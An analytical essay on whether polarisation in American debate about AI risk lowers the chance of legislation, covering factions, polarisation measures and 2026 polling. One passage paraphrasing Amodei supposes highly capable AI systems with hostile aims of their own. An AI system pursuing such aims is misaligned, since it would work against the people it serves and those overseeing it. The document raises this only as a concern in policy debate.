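# Polarisation and the quality of public debate about AI risk, and whether polarisation reduces the chance of action

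## The argument that polarisation prevents action on AI risk

AI risk is the possibility of serious harm from artificial intelligence. It includes harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination by automated systems, and harms that have not happened, up to humans losing control of AI or dying out because of it. Many people who want governments to address these risks fear that the subject will divide the public into hostile camps, as climate change did in the United States, and that laws will then stall. This fear involves several separate claims about politics, which people usually make together.

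Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, describes the future harms in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing in one country in about 2027. A national security adviser would have to ask whether the newcomers had hostile aims of their own, whether terrorists could use them, and whether a dictator or a company could seize power with their help. Even peaceful newcomers might put masses of people out of work, and the speed of change might destabilise societies in unforeseen ways. The critical scholars whom Oldenburg and Papyshev describe in *The Stories We Govern By* start instead with racial bias, surveillance and exploited workers, and reject grand stories about the future altogether.

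### The camps

Counts of the camps in the AI risk debate vary. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*, counted at least three extreme positions. Oldenburg and Papyshev also use three groups: people who warn of extinction, people who want AI unleashed, and critical scholars. *AI discourse analyzed* uses about 400,000 tweets to sort about 740 prominent accounts into five clusters, none of them populist.

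By late 2026, an account of American AI politics that omits populists leaves out a good part of it. Gage (2026) distinguishes six factions in *The AI factions*, a Higher Ground Institute guide updated three days after the November midterm elections.

Safety advocates believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic. They want binding rules on the companies that build the most capable systems, and they want both parties to treat the issue as their own. Many doubt that those companies take the danger seriously, though the camp is divided on this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established group, wants governments to halt or strictly limit development by international agreement. Anthropic builds the technology while warning about it. According to an earlier edition of the guide, Gage's *The AI Factions*, some in the camp consider Anthropic a hypocrite and others consider it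 the best hope. A week after the midterms, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) were still describing a version of that dispute in *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. They asked whether advocates should persuade developers to stop advancing or try to keep the most responsible developers in the lead.

AI ethics researchers want technology to be accountable to the people it affects, and they defend the right to refuse a harmful system even if it would work. They distrust AI companies and have long argued with safety advocates about which harms deserve regulators' attention. They spend nothing on elections, but Oldenburg and Papyshev credit their ideas with informing the European Union's AI Act.

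Accelerationists, whom Gage calls the Tech Right, want AI developed fast and with few restrictions. They expect abundance from AI, and they argue that regulation protects dominant firms and helps China. They would like a single federal law to override state laws (preemption). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote their best-known manifesto, which, on Oldenburg and Papyshev's reading, portrays people who urge caution as "Luddites" or "communists". Rinehart (2024), a more moderate member of the pro-growth side, describes in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy* attending about a dozen meetings with people from the safety movement and concluding that they knew the technology but almost none of the relevant law. Rinehart would accept even large existential risks if advanced AI reduced mortality, so a more civil debate would not have resolved that disagreement.

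The left populists, Gage's "AI Populists", care less about what AI is than about who controls it. They treat surveillance, deepfakes and job losses as real grievances and as a way to recruit people to larger demands about wealth and power. They mainly push for a moratorium on data centres, although some of them think this is the wrong goal. They distrust the industry's owners and want to make its political money a liability for any candidate who takes it.

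Right-wing populists fear for workers, families and children. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* calls them the Skeptics and describes them as the more religious and populist part of the right, worried that AI will displace American workers and that Big Tech will remake the economy to serve itself. They also distrust President Trump's own advisers. In Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies blames the unpopularity of Trump's AI policy on his adviser David Sacks, whom he describes as a representative of Big Tech. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* places Steve Bannon, Marjorie Taylor Greene and Tucker Carlson on the populist side of this rift, and Elon Musk, Andreessen and Peter Thiel on the other.

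The remaining group, the pragmatists, shapes the text of bills and stays out of campaigns. Pragmatic legislators have to build a majority from everyone else, so they have reason to distrust anyone who would rather keep the dispute going than settle it.

These groups use the same words to mean different things, which misleads outsiders. In Gage's glossary, "safety" means preventing extinction to safety advocates, preventing discrimination to ethics researchers, and protecting children to the MAGA right. Accelerationists take it to mean a scheme by big firms to capture their regulators. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared the phrase to "election integrity", which everyone supports but defines differently. Large poll majorities for "AI safety" may therefore include a good deal of disagreement, and people who fight over the word may still agree on some things.

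### What counts as action

Action here means a step that reduces AI risk and either is binding or requires the actor to give something up. One example is a California law, SB 53, which makes large AI developers disclose how they handle severe risks and, as Amodei notes, exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Another is an international agreement, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and obliges the states that ratify it to address AI's dangers to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A company commitment such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company imposes on itself, counts as action for as long as Anthropic gives something up to keep to it.

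Speeches, summit declarations and unkept pledges do not count as action under this definition. Neither would a federal law that struck down state AI rules without replacing them. The definition does not imply that action is always wise, and Rinehart would regard much of it as a mistake. The argument about polarisation is meant for people who already want action and wonder how to get it.

### The argument

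Its premises run as follows. "Adversarial discourse" means public argument that aims to defeat or discredit an opponent rather than to settle the question.

1. Debate about AI risk is polarised or becoming so.
2. Adversarial discourse is a cause of this.
3. Polarised issues get less legislation, or weaker legislation.
4. AI risk is no exception.

So adversarial discourse lowers the chance of action.

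5. Compromise, empathy and better argument would reduce the damage at an acceptable cost.

So those who want action should practise them.

Under premise 2, hostile argument can be one cause among several, but its effect must be large enough to matter. Otherwise, the first conclusion would be true but useless.

The idea behind premise 3 is that a bill in a divided legislature usually needs votes from both parties, and once opposition to AI rules becomes part of one party's identity, voting for them is too politically risky for its members. In the worst case, that party then wins an election and repeals any existing rules. But premise 3 covers only legislation, so it doesn't support a conclusion about action in general, which includes treaties and company commitments. A defender of the argument has to show that polarisation slows those too, or accept a narrower conclusion.

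The first conclusion also holds only if other things are equal. Hostile argument might divide people and, by doing so, push an issue up the agenda, so the net effect could go either way. Premise 5 is a separate assumption and may be false, because adversarial discourse could do harm that later politeness cannot undo.

### Who has made it

Amodei states this argument most compactly, in an essay published on 26 January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He writes that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", often through sensationalist social media accounts. He says they used the language of religion and science fiction and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thinks a backlash was inevitable and the issue was bound to become "culturally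 polarized and therefore gridlocked". He recommends sober, fact-based discussion and, for now, limited rules.

That paragraph contains nearly the whole argument, with premises 3 and 4 implied by the word "therefore". Amodei offers no evidence for them there. Later in the essay, he gives a different explanation for the shortage of American rules, which is that AI is worth trillions of dollars a year and that much money makes even the simplest measures hard to adopt. If the money is enough to explain the shortage, there is less reason to think polarisation caused it. Amodei also has an interest in the question, because he heads a company that the rules would bind.

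*AI safety can't afford a second cause*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong before the 2026 midterms, reaches a similar conclusion but blames different people. It sums up premise 3 as "A polarized issue is a stalled issue". In the climate case, it blames the industries that paid to make the cause look left-wing, and the activists who helped them by taking sides on every other controversy of the day. The essay compares AI safety advocates to an astronomer who finds an asteroid heading for Earth and then, between television appearances, posts about zoning reform. Viewers conclude that the asteroid cannot be very real. The essay advises advocates to campaign for the necessary AI laws and keep quiet about everything else. This advice restricts subject matter more than tone, so an advocate could follow it and still attack AI companies savagely.

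*The current AI strategic landscape*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for discussing how to do the most good), argues that a left-right split over AI is almost inevitable and would mean "a lot of trouble". The writer, a veteran of campaigns on inequality and emissions, looks for ways to interest right-wingers in the cause but does not want to pretend to be a conservative.

Leicht's *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* illustrates premise 5. Leicht argues that accelerationists and safety advocates are both wrong to believe they can win an escalating public fight, because as AI becomes a bigger issue for voters, larger political forces will take it over and leave both groups at the margins of their own coalitions. Leicht therefore proposes that they bargain while they still can. Accelerationists would get broader preemption of state AI laws, and safety advocates would get narrow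 federal rules for the most advanced systems. In this account, the danger comes from salience, the attention that voters and politicians give an issue, which even a civil campaign can raise.

So the people who hold the first conclusion disagree about premise 2. Their disagreement affects the remedy, because an advocate could soften their tone, drop other causes or avoid publicity without doing the other two.

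Events in the autumn of 2026 made it seem reasonable to fear that polarisation would prevent action on AI risk. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called consensus on federal AI rules almost unimaginable that year. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) reported that lawmakers were under growing pressure to act but agreed little about what to do. Division and inaction occurred together, but this does not show that the division caused the inaction.

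### How to reject it

A critic of premise 1 can say that the quarrels, however loud, do not follow party lines. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus is looking for common ground with libertarians on surveillance, and Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, notes that Bannon and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren ended up on the same side of an AI bill. The critic can also argue, against premise 2, that industry money, party leaders or the content of the proposals divide people, and that hostile words result from these divisions rather than cause them.

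Premise 3 fails if strong laws can still pass on a polarised issue when one side wins. The day after the midterms, Hashim (2026) judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the Democratic sweep had made strong AI legislation much more likely. However, Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill must still survive a presidential veto.

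AI may be an exception to premise 4 because alarm about it can spread through both parties at once. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the AI companies' own worst case in September 2026 was that both parties would rush to slow or stop the technology before the election. This was after a junior Anthropic employee's warning that AI could end humanity had drawn 142 million views on X.

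Finally, a critic can accept the first conclusion but reject premise 5, arguing that compromise gives away too much or that politicians have already been too timid. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) see a political divide over AI and complain that few leaders are taking a strong stand on it.

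## What polarisation is and how it is measured

Premise 1 of the argument holds that debate about AI risk is polarised or becoming so. People who accept it may mean different things by "polarised". *Understanding Polarization* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes nine meanings of polarisation, including how far apart the most extreme opinions are, how far apart the average members of two groups are, and how closely the members of each group agree. For any two of the nine, one can construct a population in which one rises while the other stays the same or falls. The same public can therefore be polarised about AI on one measure and not on another at the same time. A single survey can show that a public is polarised, but researchers have to repeat the same question to show that it is becoming so.

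### Opinions and parties

Issue polarisation means that opinions on one question move towards opposite ends of the range. Fiorina (2024) illustrates it in *Once More Unto the Breach* with two curves. One is a bell curve, with most people near the middle, and the other has a peak at each end, with few people between them.

Researchers often measure polarisation with the standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. Another measure, the bimodality coefficient, is meant to detect two clusters of answers. Its basic formula is (s² + 1)/k, where s is skewness (how lopsided the answers are) and k is kurtosis (how much of the variation comes from answers far from the average). The coefficient is about 0.33 for a bell curve, about 0.56 when answers are spread evenly across the range, and 1, its maximum, when everyone holds one of just two views. It doesn't measure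 how far apart the two views are, so a public split between 4.9 and 5.1 on a ten-point scale also scores 1. It therefore needs to be read alongside the standard deviation.

Sorting means that opinions line up with party or group membership, whether or not they become more extreme. The usual measures are the overlap coefficient, which is the share of the two parties' opinion distributions that coincides, and the gap between the parties' average opinions.

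Suppose 100 people rate their support for strict AI rules from 0 to 10. Fifty answer 8 and fifty answer 2. The average is 5, the standard deviation is 3 and the bimodality coefficient is 1. If these people belong to two parties of 50, each with 25 members at 8 and 25 at 2, both parties average 5. The gap between the party averages is 0, and the overlap between the parties' answers is 100%.

Twenty opponents of strict rules then move from party A to party B, and twenty supporters move from B to A, without anyone changing their mind. Party A now has 45 members at 8 and 5 at 2, so it averages 7.4. Party B has the reverse and averages 2.6. The gap between the party averages has risen from 0 to 4.8 and the overlap has fallen to 20%, but opinion across the whole public has not changed.

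Party averages alone could not show whether this had happened or whether the public had started at 5 and moved apart. Distinguishing the two requires the full spread of answers from both years.

Each party's standard deviation did fall, however, from 3 to 1.8, because its members now agree more. Mehlhaff's *Mass Polarization across Time and Space* defines polarisation as distance between groups combined with agreement within them, and by that definition sorting is one way for a population to polarise. Fiorina thinks this stretches the word. Americans fought bitterly over civil rights and Vietnam while the Democratic Party contained both sides of each dispute, and a definition that requires a split between parties would exclude those conflicts. For AI, it is worth keeping "sorting" and "polarisation" as separate terms because premise 3 is about parties, and disagreement between parties can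 deadlock a legislature even if voters are no more extreme than before.

American politics in general looks more like the example than like a public moving to the extremes. Fiorina finds that the shares of Americans who call themselves liberal, moderate or conservative have barely moved in half a century. But the Democrats, who had as many conservatives as liberals in 1980, now have five liberals for every conservative. Polarization Research Lab's *Mass Polarization*, a summary of a 2016 paper by Yphtach Lelkes, similarly reports no growing divergence in the public as a whole but shrinking common ground between people who identify with the two parties. Politicians, donors and activists sorted earlier and more thoroughly than ordinary voters, and about a quarter of Republicans still think abortion should always be a woman's own choice.

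The gap between groups depends on how the researcher defines them. Safety advocates and accelerationists will always be far apart on AI rules, because their opinions on those rules define the two camps. The gap measures sorting only when the researcher defines the groups by something else, such as party, religion or occupation.

### Dislike of the other side

Affective polarisation is dislike of the other group as people. The standard measure comes from the American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, which asks people to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers subtract each person's rating of the other party from the rating of their own. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019), in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States*, report that this difference rose from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87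 in 2016. It rose because people rated the other party lower, not because they rated their own higher. According to Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025), the average rating of the opposite party in live interviews fell from 48 in 1978 to 31 in 2016 and 26 in 2024. People who fill in the survey by themselves give ratings 6 to 8 points lower.

A rating of 26 may not amount to hatred. Fiorina (2024), in *What About Affective Polarization*, argues that many respondents are cheering for their team, which has no consequences for them. He cites a survey by Eitan Hersh in which about one in five baseball fans would object to their child marrying a fan of a rival team, much the same as the share of Democrats who would object to a Republican. Druckman, Klar and colleagues, in *(Mis)estimating Affective Polarization*, find that people asked about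 the other party picture politically engaged ideologues, who are not typical of its voters, so it is unclear whom the ratings describe. A low rating may also simply reflect disagreement about policy, which the thermometer is supposed to exclude.

I would not conclude that the dislike is all talk, and neither does the behavioural evidence.

In one experiment that Iyengar and colleagues describe, participants chose between two high-school students for a scholarship. About 80% picked the applicant from their own party, and even when the applicant from the other party had clearly better grades, the chance of choosing that applicant never rose above 30%. In *Partisan Hearts, Polarized Minds*, however, Bankert and Zingher (2026) review earlier research and note that strong attachment to a party need not bring hostility.

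The usual feeling thermometer asks people to rate political parties, so it doesn't measure how safety advocates and accelerationists feel about each other. Researchers would have to ask members of each camp to rate the other.

### Beliefs about the gap

Perceived polarisation is how far apart people believe the groups are. Researchers ask respondents to place the typical Democrat and the typical Republican on a scale. They then compare the gap between those placements with the gap between the positions Democrats and Republicans report for themselves.

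The classic finding is that people overestimate the gap between the parties. The political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Neil Malhotra surveyed 510 Americans using a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Pacific Standard's *(Mis)perceiving Political Polarization* reports that Democrats placed themselves at about 3.4 and Republicans at about 4.5, but respondents put the typical Democrat at 2.9 and the typical Republican at 5.1. The perceived gap was 2.2 points, twice the real one. Most of the error concerned the other party, with Democrats placing Republicans nearly a point too far to the right. Levendusky and Malhotra (2014) observe that news media usually portray the country as deeply divided because this makes for more exciting journalism.

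Later work complicates this. In *American partisans vastly under-estimate the diversity of other partisans' policy attitudes*, Dias, Lelkes and Pearl suspected that asking about one "typical" member was part of the problem. In five studies with 9,405 participants, they instead asked people to place 20 tokens along an 11-point scale to show where 20 members of a party would stand on abortion, border control or guns. People overestimated and underestimated the average member's extremity about equally often. But they underestimated the spread of opinion within each party by more than a factor of two, and the error was nearly as large for their own party as for the other.

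The difference matters for bargaining over AI. A Democrat who slightly overestimates the average Republican's hostility to AI rules may still look for Republican allies, but has no reason to if he thinks all Republicans share that hostility. Dias and colleagues also found that people who saw more variety in the other party felt warmer towards it, although this correlation doesn't show which causes which.

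*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, June 2026) tested what happens when a conversation breaks people's expectations about the parties. In the experiment, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose a political issue, wrote down their position on it, and then had a short exchange with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to the participant's own party or the other one, and separately assigned it to agree or disagree with the participant. They challenged expectations by having a chatbot from the other party agree, or one from the participant's own party disagree, rather than by giving people correct figures about party opinion.

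Kim and colleagues compared each group with participants who had talked to an agreeing chatbot from their own party. An agreeing opponent lowered affective polarisation by 5.3 points, from an average of 47.5 before the conversations, and perceived polarisation by 9.6 points, from an average of 49.5. A disagreeing ally lowered them by 3.1 and 4.6 points. People who talked to an agreeing opponent mostly felt warmer towards the other party, while those who talked to a disagreeing ally mostly felt cooler towards their own. Feeling cooler towards one's own party also shrinks the thermometer difference, but most people would not call that reconciliation. Nobody's position on the issue shifted noticeably in either case.

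At least four weeks later, 1,627 of the participants answered a follow-up survey, and nearly all the effects had disappeared, except that people who had talked to a disagreeing ally still saw their own party as further from them on the issue. Kim and colleagues treat the immediate results as an upper bound on lasting change. The choice of comparison group may also have enlarged the differences, since talking to an agreeable ally might itself make people more partisan. Participants enjoyed the surprising conversations less, and people might object to a campaign that used chatbots for this purpose even before it began. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) found that people in the United States and Britain judged political outreach less acceptable when an AI conducted it.

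### Opposing what the other side supports

Negative polarisation means taking a position because a side one dislikes holds the opposite one. For example, someone who supports AI licensing might turn against it after a politician they detest endorses it. An ordinary poll cannot detect this, because people who oppose licensing on its merits give the same answer as people who oppose it because of who supports it.

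The standard test is an experiment with party cues, which are signals from party leaders about what position their supporters should take. Researchers describe the same policy to everyone, tell a randomly chosen group that the other party's leaders support it, and measure how much lower support is in that group than among people who heard no endorsement. If 60% of Republicans supported licensing without a cue and 48% did after hearing that Democratic leaders favoured it, the effect would be 12 percentage points. Researchers also need a separate group that hears only its own leaders' position, so that they can distinguish opposition to the other party from loyalty to one's own. Dias and colleagues cite earlier research that found both effects.

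### Conditions that resemble polarisation

A hundred people with a hundred different views of AI disagree a great deal, but they are not polarised on Mehlhaff's definition, which requires groups whose members agree with one another.

Incivility is a manner of speaking, which researchers usually measure by counting insults, mockery and the like in what people write. It can accompany polarisation but is not the same thing. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the chatbot stayed civil in every condition, yet polarisation afterwards depended on which party it claimed to belong to and whether it agreed with the participant, so tone could not explain the differences. People in the same camp can also be vicious to each other over a detail.

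Salience, or how much attention people give an issue, is different from polarisation. Pollsters often measure salience by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. People can pay more attention to an issue while still agreeing about it, as they might after an AI accident that frightened everyone.

An issue is politicised when it moves from specialists to parties, elections and legislatures. One rough measure of politicisation is how often news stories about the issue mention politicians. An issue can be thoroughly politicised without becoming polarised if both parties compete to promise the toughest rules. Safety advocates who want laws cannot avoid politicisation altogether, because legislators have to take up the issue before they can vote on it.

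### Three hard cases

Two camps of AI experts could respect each other even if one put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, the other put it at 60%, and almost nobody was in between. This would be strong issue polarisation with no affective polarisation. It would also be sorting if the camps matched some other division, such as the one between company employees and academics. It would give premise 3 little support unless the political parties sided with opposing camps. Legislators might still delay a bill because the experts disagreed, but the obstacle would then be uncertainty, which a friendlier debate would not remove.

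Now suppose two parties both want AI rules, but each distrusts the rules the other proposes. Both average 8 on support for strict rules, so the gap is 0, while the thermometer may show a difference of 40 degrees. A bill could fail even though the usual poll question would find no disagreement. In an interview with The Pennsylvania Gazette, Levendusky said that this kind of animosity lowers support for compromise between parties, which leaves politicians little reason to attempt it. But the parties may also mean different things by "strict rules". Researchers could check by showing people the same bill under either party's name. If support depends on the name, distrust explains much of the opposition.

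In the last case, the public agrees but its leaders are divided, so the relevant measure is how legislators vote. Between 1969 and 1976, members of each party in Congress voted with their party about 65% of the time. Between 2001 and 2004, Republicans did so 90% of the time and Democrats 85%, according to figures that Bramson and colleagues cite. Fiorina, in *Polarization Is Not the Problem*, blames the country's political troubles on two sorted parties rather than on its citizens. Legislators can also misjudge what voters want. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, found that state legislative politicians of both parties greatly overestimated their constituents' support for conservative policies. So a poll in which most voters favour AI rules cannot refute premise 1 as a claim about Congress.

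### What the opposite of polarisation would be

People who want less polarisation over AI may want any of several things. One is consensus, where nearly everyone holds about the same view. In the example of 100 people, most would answer, say, 7, and the standard deviation would be close to 0. Consensus would make a law easy to pass, but it can be mistaken, and a public that agreed AI was harmless would also have reached a consensus.

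A plurality of views means that people hold many different positions and no two camps dominate. *Measures of Polarization and Diversity* (Bramson, Grim and colleagues, 2013) treats diversity and polarisation as related properties of how opinions are distributed. Measures of polarisation can give conflicting results. If the 100 people spread out roughly evenly from 0 to 10, the standard deviation is about 3.2, slightly higher than when they stood in two blocks at 2 and 8, but the bimodality coefficient falls from 1 to about 0.56. A researcher who used only the standard deviation would report that the public had become more polarised, even though its two camps had dissolved.

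Disagreement is cross-cutting when it does not follow party lines, though people can still differ sharply. The example began this way, with half of each party at 8 and half at 2. Iyengar and colleagues describe research by Lilliana Mason that traces affective polarisation to the loss of cross-cutting divisions, as race, religion and ideology came to line up with party. Cross-cutting disagreement can still lead to violence, as the conflicts over civil rights and Vietnam did more often than today's politics does.

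For someone who wants to pass a law, though, it may be enough. Levendusky thinks that some polarisation is useful because it gives voters a clear choice, but that too much produces gridlock. A bill needs a majority, which can come from parts of both parties while other parts of both oppose it. In 1964, southern Democrats filibustered the civil rights bill for 57 days, and 27 Republican senators joined northern Democrats to end the filibuster.

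## How divided the public and politicians are over AI

Most Democratic and Republican voters want AI rules that put safety first. Democrats are more worried than Republicans, and the two sides disagree about some of the rules' downsides, such as falling behind China. Pollsters often mix worry, demand for rules and willingness to accept their downsides, so headlines can make the same public look united or divided. All of the polling here is American.

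### Whether people are worried

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026 about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast" and 8% "too slow". Among Democrats, 76% chose "too fast", compared with 54% of Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that, a few days earlier, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans had called AI's risks "very serious".

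The parties are closer on whether advanced AI could destroy humanity. In September, Politico asked more than 2,000 adults how likely this was. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate chance, as did 60% of Trump voters. The 17% of Americans who were "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity came equally from both groups.

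The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI depends heavily on the question asked. In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely. When YouGov (2026) asked whether everyone on Earth would die if anybody built a superintelligence, 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. These answers are compatible, because people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. But advocates who say most Americans fear extinction and critics who say few do can both cite a poll.

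### Whether they want rules

In the Quinnipiac poll, 91% said it was important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI. Hardly anyone opposes guardrails in general, so that figure is weak evidence of support for any particular law. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, a September 2026 survey of 1,074 likely voters, included an alternative to regulation. In that survey, 64% said the government needed to regulate AI, and 26% said it should stay out of the way and let the free market decide.

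In a May 2026 Fox News poll of 1,002 registered voters, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans said AI regulation should prioritise protecting the public over promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey together, which makes a slanted question less likely. *Trump and AI* (2026), a September online poll of 1,007 likely voters with no named sponsor, also found that large majorities of both parties put safety ahead of innovation, with 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans doing so.

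Age divided the Fox respondents more than party did. 66% of voters under 30 put protecting the public first, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over.

Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, reports strong support in both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI and for a government-designed test of AI developers.

However, people who want rules may not trust the government to enforce them. According to the University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI's Societal Impact*, 67% of Americans have little or no confidence that the government can regulate AI, and Democrats are more sceptical than Republicans. One likely reason is that a Republican administration would currently do the regulating. A Democratic legislator could therefore want strict rules but vote against giving enforcement power to an agency whose head Trump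 would appoint.

### What they would give up

In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% opposed it.

People are more divided over a pause. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough that development should pause, including 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters. By contrast, 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters preferred to keep building powerful AI for its benefits, so even Trump voters leaned slightly towards a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that people preferred slowing AI to stopping it. Some people who chose a pause in the Politico poll might have chosen a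 slowdown if the poll had offered one.

Wording matters just as much in questions about losing ground to China. In December 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 voters preferred a careful approach that managed the risks, and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The question did not present losing the lead as a consequence of being careful. In September 2026, Politico asked whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that the public was split, with Trump's voters especially keen to keep the lead.

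The parties also disagree about working with other governments. In the May Fox poll, about 6 in 10 Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, and about 6 in 10 Republicans wanted it to act alone. An international treaty, which many safety advocates consider essential, could therefore face more partisan opposition than a domestic safety law.

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI, burden the people who live near them. In the YouGov poll of 29 May–1 June, 64% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed building them in their own communities. Opposition was lower in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), at 57% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans, but that survey let people answer "neither", and 30% did.

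The table shows the percentage in each party who gave the answer described. For the two Politico questions, it compares Harris voters with Trump voters.

| Subject | Answer | Fieldwork in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap (points) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worry | AI is developing too fast | September | 76 | 54 | 22 | Labow |
| Worry | AI's risks are very serious | September | 53 | 29 | 24 | YouGov |
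| Worry | At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | September | 70 | 60 | 10 | Landymore |
| Rules | Protect the public before promoting innovation | May | 83 | 77 | 6 | Balara |
| Rules | Safety before innovation | September | 80 | 73 | 7 | *Trump and AI* |
| Cost | Pause development (Politico) | September | 58 | 44 | 14 | Landymore |
| Cost | Coordinate regulation with other countries | May | about 60 | about 40 | about 20 | Balara |
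| Cost | Oppose local data centres | May–June | 64 | 52 | 12 | YouGov |
| Cost | Oppose local data centres | February–March | 57 | 38 | 19 | Annenberg Public Policy Center |

The two parties clearly took opposite sides on only one of these questions, coordination with other countries. On most of the others, Democrats and Republicans favoured the same answer, though Republicans did so by a smaller margin.

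Annenberg also published the full spread of answers on data centres, in five steps from strong support to strong opposition, which can show whether the public forms two separate blocs. The two parties' answers overlap by 81%. For the whole sample, the bimodality coefficient is about 0.54, close to the value for answers spread evenly across the range and far below the 1 that two solid blocs would produce. Data centres are only one part of the AI debate, and people can dislike them because of noise or electricity bills. Still, they are one of its most heated questions, and the public was only mildly divided along party lines.

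### Whether the parties are moving apart

The best time series comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It has barely moved since, and was 52% again in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026).

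During those years, Republicans became less concerned about AI and Democrats became more concerned. In 2023, 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats were more concerned than excited, according to Pew figures reported by the news site Mahoning Matters. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports shares of 50% and 51% for June 2025. These similar shares may show the two parties passing each other rather than reaching a consensus.

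Polls from 2026 fit the second reading. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say AI is developing too fast, by 9 points in YouGov's poll of 9–11 May, 5 points in its poll three weeks later and 22 points in the AP-NORC poll in September. The overall share who said "too fast" changed much less. It was 59% in a January Fox News poll reported in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and between 63% and 71% in the later polls by Pew, YouGov and AP-NORC.

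The jump to 22 points is weaker evidence than it looks because AP-NORC and YouGov use different samples and wording, and YouGov's own gap shrank by 4 points in three weeks. AP-NORC's margin of error is 2.9 points for the whole sample, larger for each party, and larger still for the difference between them. But Pew's figures also show Democrats growing more worried relative to Republicans since 2023. Over the same period, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican who champions the AI industry. That could have reassured Republicans and alarmed Democrats even if neither group learned anything new about AI.

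So premise 1 is weak as a description of how American voters see AI now, but stronger as a prediction. Their disagreement is mostly one of degree, but it has begun to follow party lines.

### Weak opinions and party cues

Few voters give AI much priority. In the poll that Jain describes, which covered 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two.

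People who have thought little about a subject often form an opinion only when a pollster asks, using whatever the question provides, so even a label can change the result. *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It* (Saunders, 2026) cites November 2025 polling by David Shor, who works with Democrats. The seven giant technology companies that investors call the Magnificent Seven had an average net favourability of +34, while "Big Tech" had −2.

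Party cues can have a much larger effect than that. The classic demonstration is Geoffrey Cohen's *Party over Policy* (2003). Cohen gave American students descriptions of a welfare programme. One version was very generous, paying about $800 a month to a family with one child, and another was very strict, paying $250. When no party was mentioned, liberal students preferred the generous version and conservative students the strict one. Cohen told other students which party's members of Congress supported the programme. Those students favoured whatever their own party supported, even when that meant liberals backing the strict version or conservatives the generous one. The programme's contents no longer made much difference, although the students believed they had judged it on its contents.

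Cohen's participants were students, and they had no reason to doubt what he told them about the parties' positions. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate* (2011), John Bullock found that when people had a fair amount of information about a policy, that information affected their views at least as much as party cues did. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because most voters know little about AI bills.

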